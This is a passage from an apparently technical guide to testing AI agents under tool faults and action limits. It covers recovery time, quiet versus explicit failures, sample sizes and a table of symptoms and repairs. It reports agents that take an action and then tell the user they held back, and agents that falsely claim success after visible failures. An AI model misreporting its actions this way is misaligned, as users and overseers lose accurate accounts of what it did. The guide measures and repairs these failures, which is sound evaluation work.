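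Agents also make the opposite error of taking an action and then telling the user that they hadn't. In *AgentAbstain*, this happened in 2.6% of the runs in which the agents should have held back. Liu and colleagues caught most of these cases by checking the log of tool calls as well as having a language model judge the final answer.

Success and violations belong side by side because a low violation rate can hide compliant failures.

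### Recovery time

The direct test for windup compares the agent's recovery time across runs in which the limit is active for different lengths of time. If the agent takes longer to recover when the limit was active for longer, something it carries from step to step probably grew during that time.

In the heated chamber, 20 seconds with the target out of reach led to a delay of 39 seconds. With the same equations, 10 seconds out of reach led to a delay of 19 seconds, and 40 seconds led to a delay of 79 seconds. Back-calculation with Tt = 1 removes the delay in all three cases.

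A delay that doesn't depend on the length of the limit has a different cause. For example, the agent may be waiting before its next retry, or may not have detected that the limit has ended. An agent that has learned to split payments into 200-dollar transfers will keep doing so after the bank lifts the cap. Its ledger is correct, and the only harm is the extra transfers. Testers can identify this case by telling the agent in half of the runs that the limit has ended. If it recovers at once in those runs, it only lacked that information.

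Tool calls are a better unit than seconds for measuring a language-model agent's recovery time. In the invoice example, the agent has recovered once its ledger matches the bank's balance and it has dealt with the three underpaid invoices. If it does this after the eighth invoice, the recovery time is three invoices. Some agents won't recover within the run. Leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it is, so it's better to report their share, and to use the median recovery time if more than half of the runs recovered.

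The number of calls also depends on how much work the recovery requires. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, therefore compare the agent with the shortest possible recovery. If c is the number of calls the agent made from the fault to the end of the task, and c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, the cost is

```
1 − c*/c   if the agent completed the task
1          if it did not
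```

An agent that could have finished in three calls but used six has a cost of 0.5.

### Loud and quiet failures

A useful model for such a test is Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The study used 24 tasks with several steps each, set in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel service. Six models attempted every task with working tools and with each of four faults:

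- a call timed out
- a tool was reported as unavailable
- a call was rejected as if one of its inputs had been renamed
- a call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

Each fault was meant to occur once, partway through the task, with later calls working normally. There were 1,920 trials, including some with an extra instruction in the prompt. Kraishan left out 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

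A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge read one call, its result and the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched a person's in 86% of 92 trials.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

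Results for the three explicit errors were within half a point of one another, although each error required a different response. Agents seem to react mainly to whether they get an error message.

The test needs runs without a fault because agents sometimes raise false alarms. The last row shows that they reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% must be false alarms that coincided with a fault. If false alarms are equally common when an agent misses the wrong value, agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values, since (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268) = 0.44.

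After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12% to 22% of trials, but they made three or more identical calls in a row in fewer than 2%. A harness that blocks only identical repeats would therefore miss most of these sequences. Many of the sequences may be reasonable, because an agent that changes its inputs may be correcting its call.

Kraishan also compared three *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often, and there was no sign that reasoning made the agents safer under faults. However, three pairs are too few for a general rule, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those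 calls never ran.

One pair of models also ran with an added prompt instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. This changed detection by 0.6 and 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Zhu and colleagues did get better results with a longer prompt that warned that tools might fail and described how to recover. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 42% of the tasks that included faults, up from 22%. The tasks differed too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but advice on what to do next may help more than a request to be careful.

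Even with the longer prompt, quiet faults remained much harder to recover from. On average, the nine models recovered from 81% of temporary faults with an error message and 28% of those without one. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and 18%.

### What carries over to limits on actions

Kraishan's quiet fault changed the result the agent read but not the action itself. If the agent requested a transfer, the full transfer went through even when the reply contained a wrong number. With a silent cap, by contrast, the reply looks normal but the state of the account is wrong.

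The results for explicit errors probably carry over to refusals, since the agent gets an error message in both cases. The 58.8% is more likely to be too high for a silent limit, because a corrupted value, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, can contradict something the agent already knows, while "success" after a capped transfer does not.

The recovery figures in Kraishan's study don't apply to silent caps. Wrong values barely affected the final state in that study because the environment had executed every action correctly. If an agent doesn't notice a silent cap, the invoice stays unpaid. A test of a limit therefore has to change the action itself, as Yang and colleagues' benchmark does.

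A single fault also can't show windup, which takes time to build up. The models were not the strongest of late 2026 either, so a company should measure the rates for its own agent.

### Two traps in reading the results

*Two runs can end differently even without a limit.* Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% when one run had a timeout. That difference of about 4 points could be chance, whereas using 100% as the baseline would wrongly attribute a 40-point loss to the timeout. Only the unavailable tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

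The normal rate also varied from 42% to 84% between models, so each model needs its own repeated runs without a limit. Where possible, it is better to check the conditions that matter, such as whether each supplier has received 500 dollars, because two runs may pay the invoices in a different order and both be correct.

*A transcript doesn't contain the executed action.* A judge that reads only the transcript therefore tends to blame the agent, as happened with the damaged shell commands. Having the judge go through each run step by step didn't solve this. In Yang and colleagues' test of that procedure, it blamed the path for 29 of the 56 failures that the path had caused, but also for 20 of the 46 that the path hadn't caused.

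The judge should see both logs, and a program should compute whatever it can, such as the balance and the number of attempts. The judge then only has to interpret what the agent said.

You can also rerun the agent's recorded actions without the limit. If they now succeed, the limit caused the failure. This works best for silent limits, because the agent hasn't reacted to them. After a refusal, the recording may include retries. If the agent tried a 500-dollar order three times, rerunning the recording without the cap would spend 1,500 dollars.

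### How many runs are enough

Suppose the false completion rate is 40% with a silent cap, and you want to know whether announcing the cap reduces it to 20%. The usual formula for the number of runs in each group is

```
n = ( 1.96·√(2·p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) )² / (p1 − p2)²
```

where p1 and p2 are the two rates and p is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.4 and 0.2,

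```
n = (1.96·0.648 + 0.84·0.632)² / 0.04 = 81.1
```

so each group needs 82 runs. Telling 40% from 30% takes 356.

The 82 runs counted in each group have to be failed runs, because the rate is a share of failures. If half of all runs fail, each group needs about 164 runs to produce 82 failures.

Repeated runs of the same task add less information than runs of different tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. With m runs per task and a correlation of r between their outcomes, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)·r. For four runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the number of failed runs needed rises from 82 to 156.

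Small tests can easily mislead. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested agents built on the older models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and concluded that rate limits did the most harm of the faults tested one at a time. Agents completed 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) with rate limits and 79 of 80 (98.75%) with timeouts, a difference that could easily be chance.

A result of "no difference" needs the same care. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) compared different warnings about suspicious tool results on 114 pairs of runs. They estimate that a comparison of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

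### From symptom to repair

Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings described what was wrong with a result and listed other tools the agent could use. Across four models, the warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. As with refusals, telling agents what they could do next helped. In a separate comparison with two models, a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11 points.

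If the agent misreports a failure it could see, changing the form of its report may be enough to fix this. *Failure-Transparent Agents* tested this with 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. Six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of their answers. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%. People judged 98.8% of the answers useful. All the tools in the test had failed, so the test can't show whether the form makes agents doubt correct results.

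In the same benchmark, false claims were most common when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. For three of the models, the rate on these tasks was 85% without special instructions. A test should therefore include questions such as "Is it paid, yes or no?"

The following table matches the symptoms that a test may reveal with their likely causes and the repairs to try first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
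|---|---|---|
| Recovery takes longer the longer the limit was active | Windup | Correct the carried state with the executed action |
| Recovery takes equally long after short and long limits | The agent is waiting, or doesn't know the limit has ended | Give a retry time, or announce the end of the limit |
| The record is wrong although every reply was "success" | A silent limit | Return the executed action, and check the true state after each step |
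| The record is wrong although the reply gave the executed amount | The agent ignores the result | Let the harness keep the ledger |
| The agent repeats identical calls | It can't tell a refusal from a technical fault | State that the limit refused the call and whether this is final |
| The agent keeps changing its inputs after refusals | It is guessing at the limit | Suggest an allowed action, and cap the attempts |
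| There are few violations but also few completed tasks | The limit blocks actions the task needs | Check the permissions, then offer an allowed alternative |
| The agent claims success after a visible failure | The report doesn't have to include evidence | Require the four fields, and compare the claim with the true state |
| The agent claims it held back, but the log contains the action | It acted before it checked | Require the check before any action that is hard to undo |
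| A learning agent always chooses actions far beyond the limit | Action aliasing or a drifting policy mean | Penalise the correction or the mean |
| A learning agent avoids places where the limit applies | Training rewarded it for avoiding the limit | Change which action it learns from, or compensate it for interventions |
| The agent fails equally often without the limit | A problem with the agent or the task | Fix that before changing the limit |
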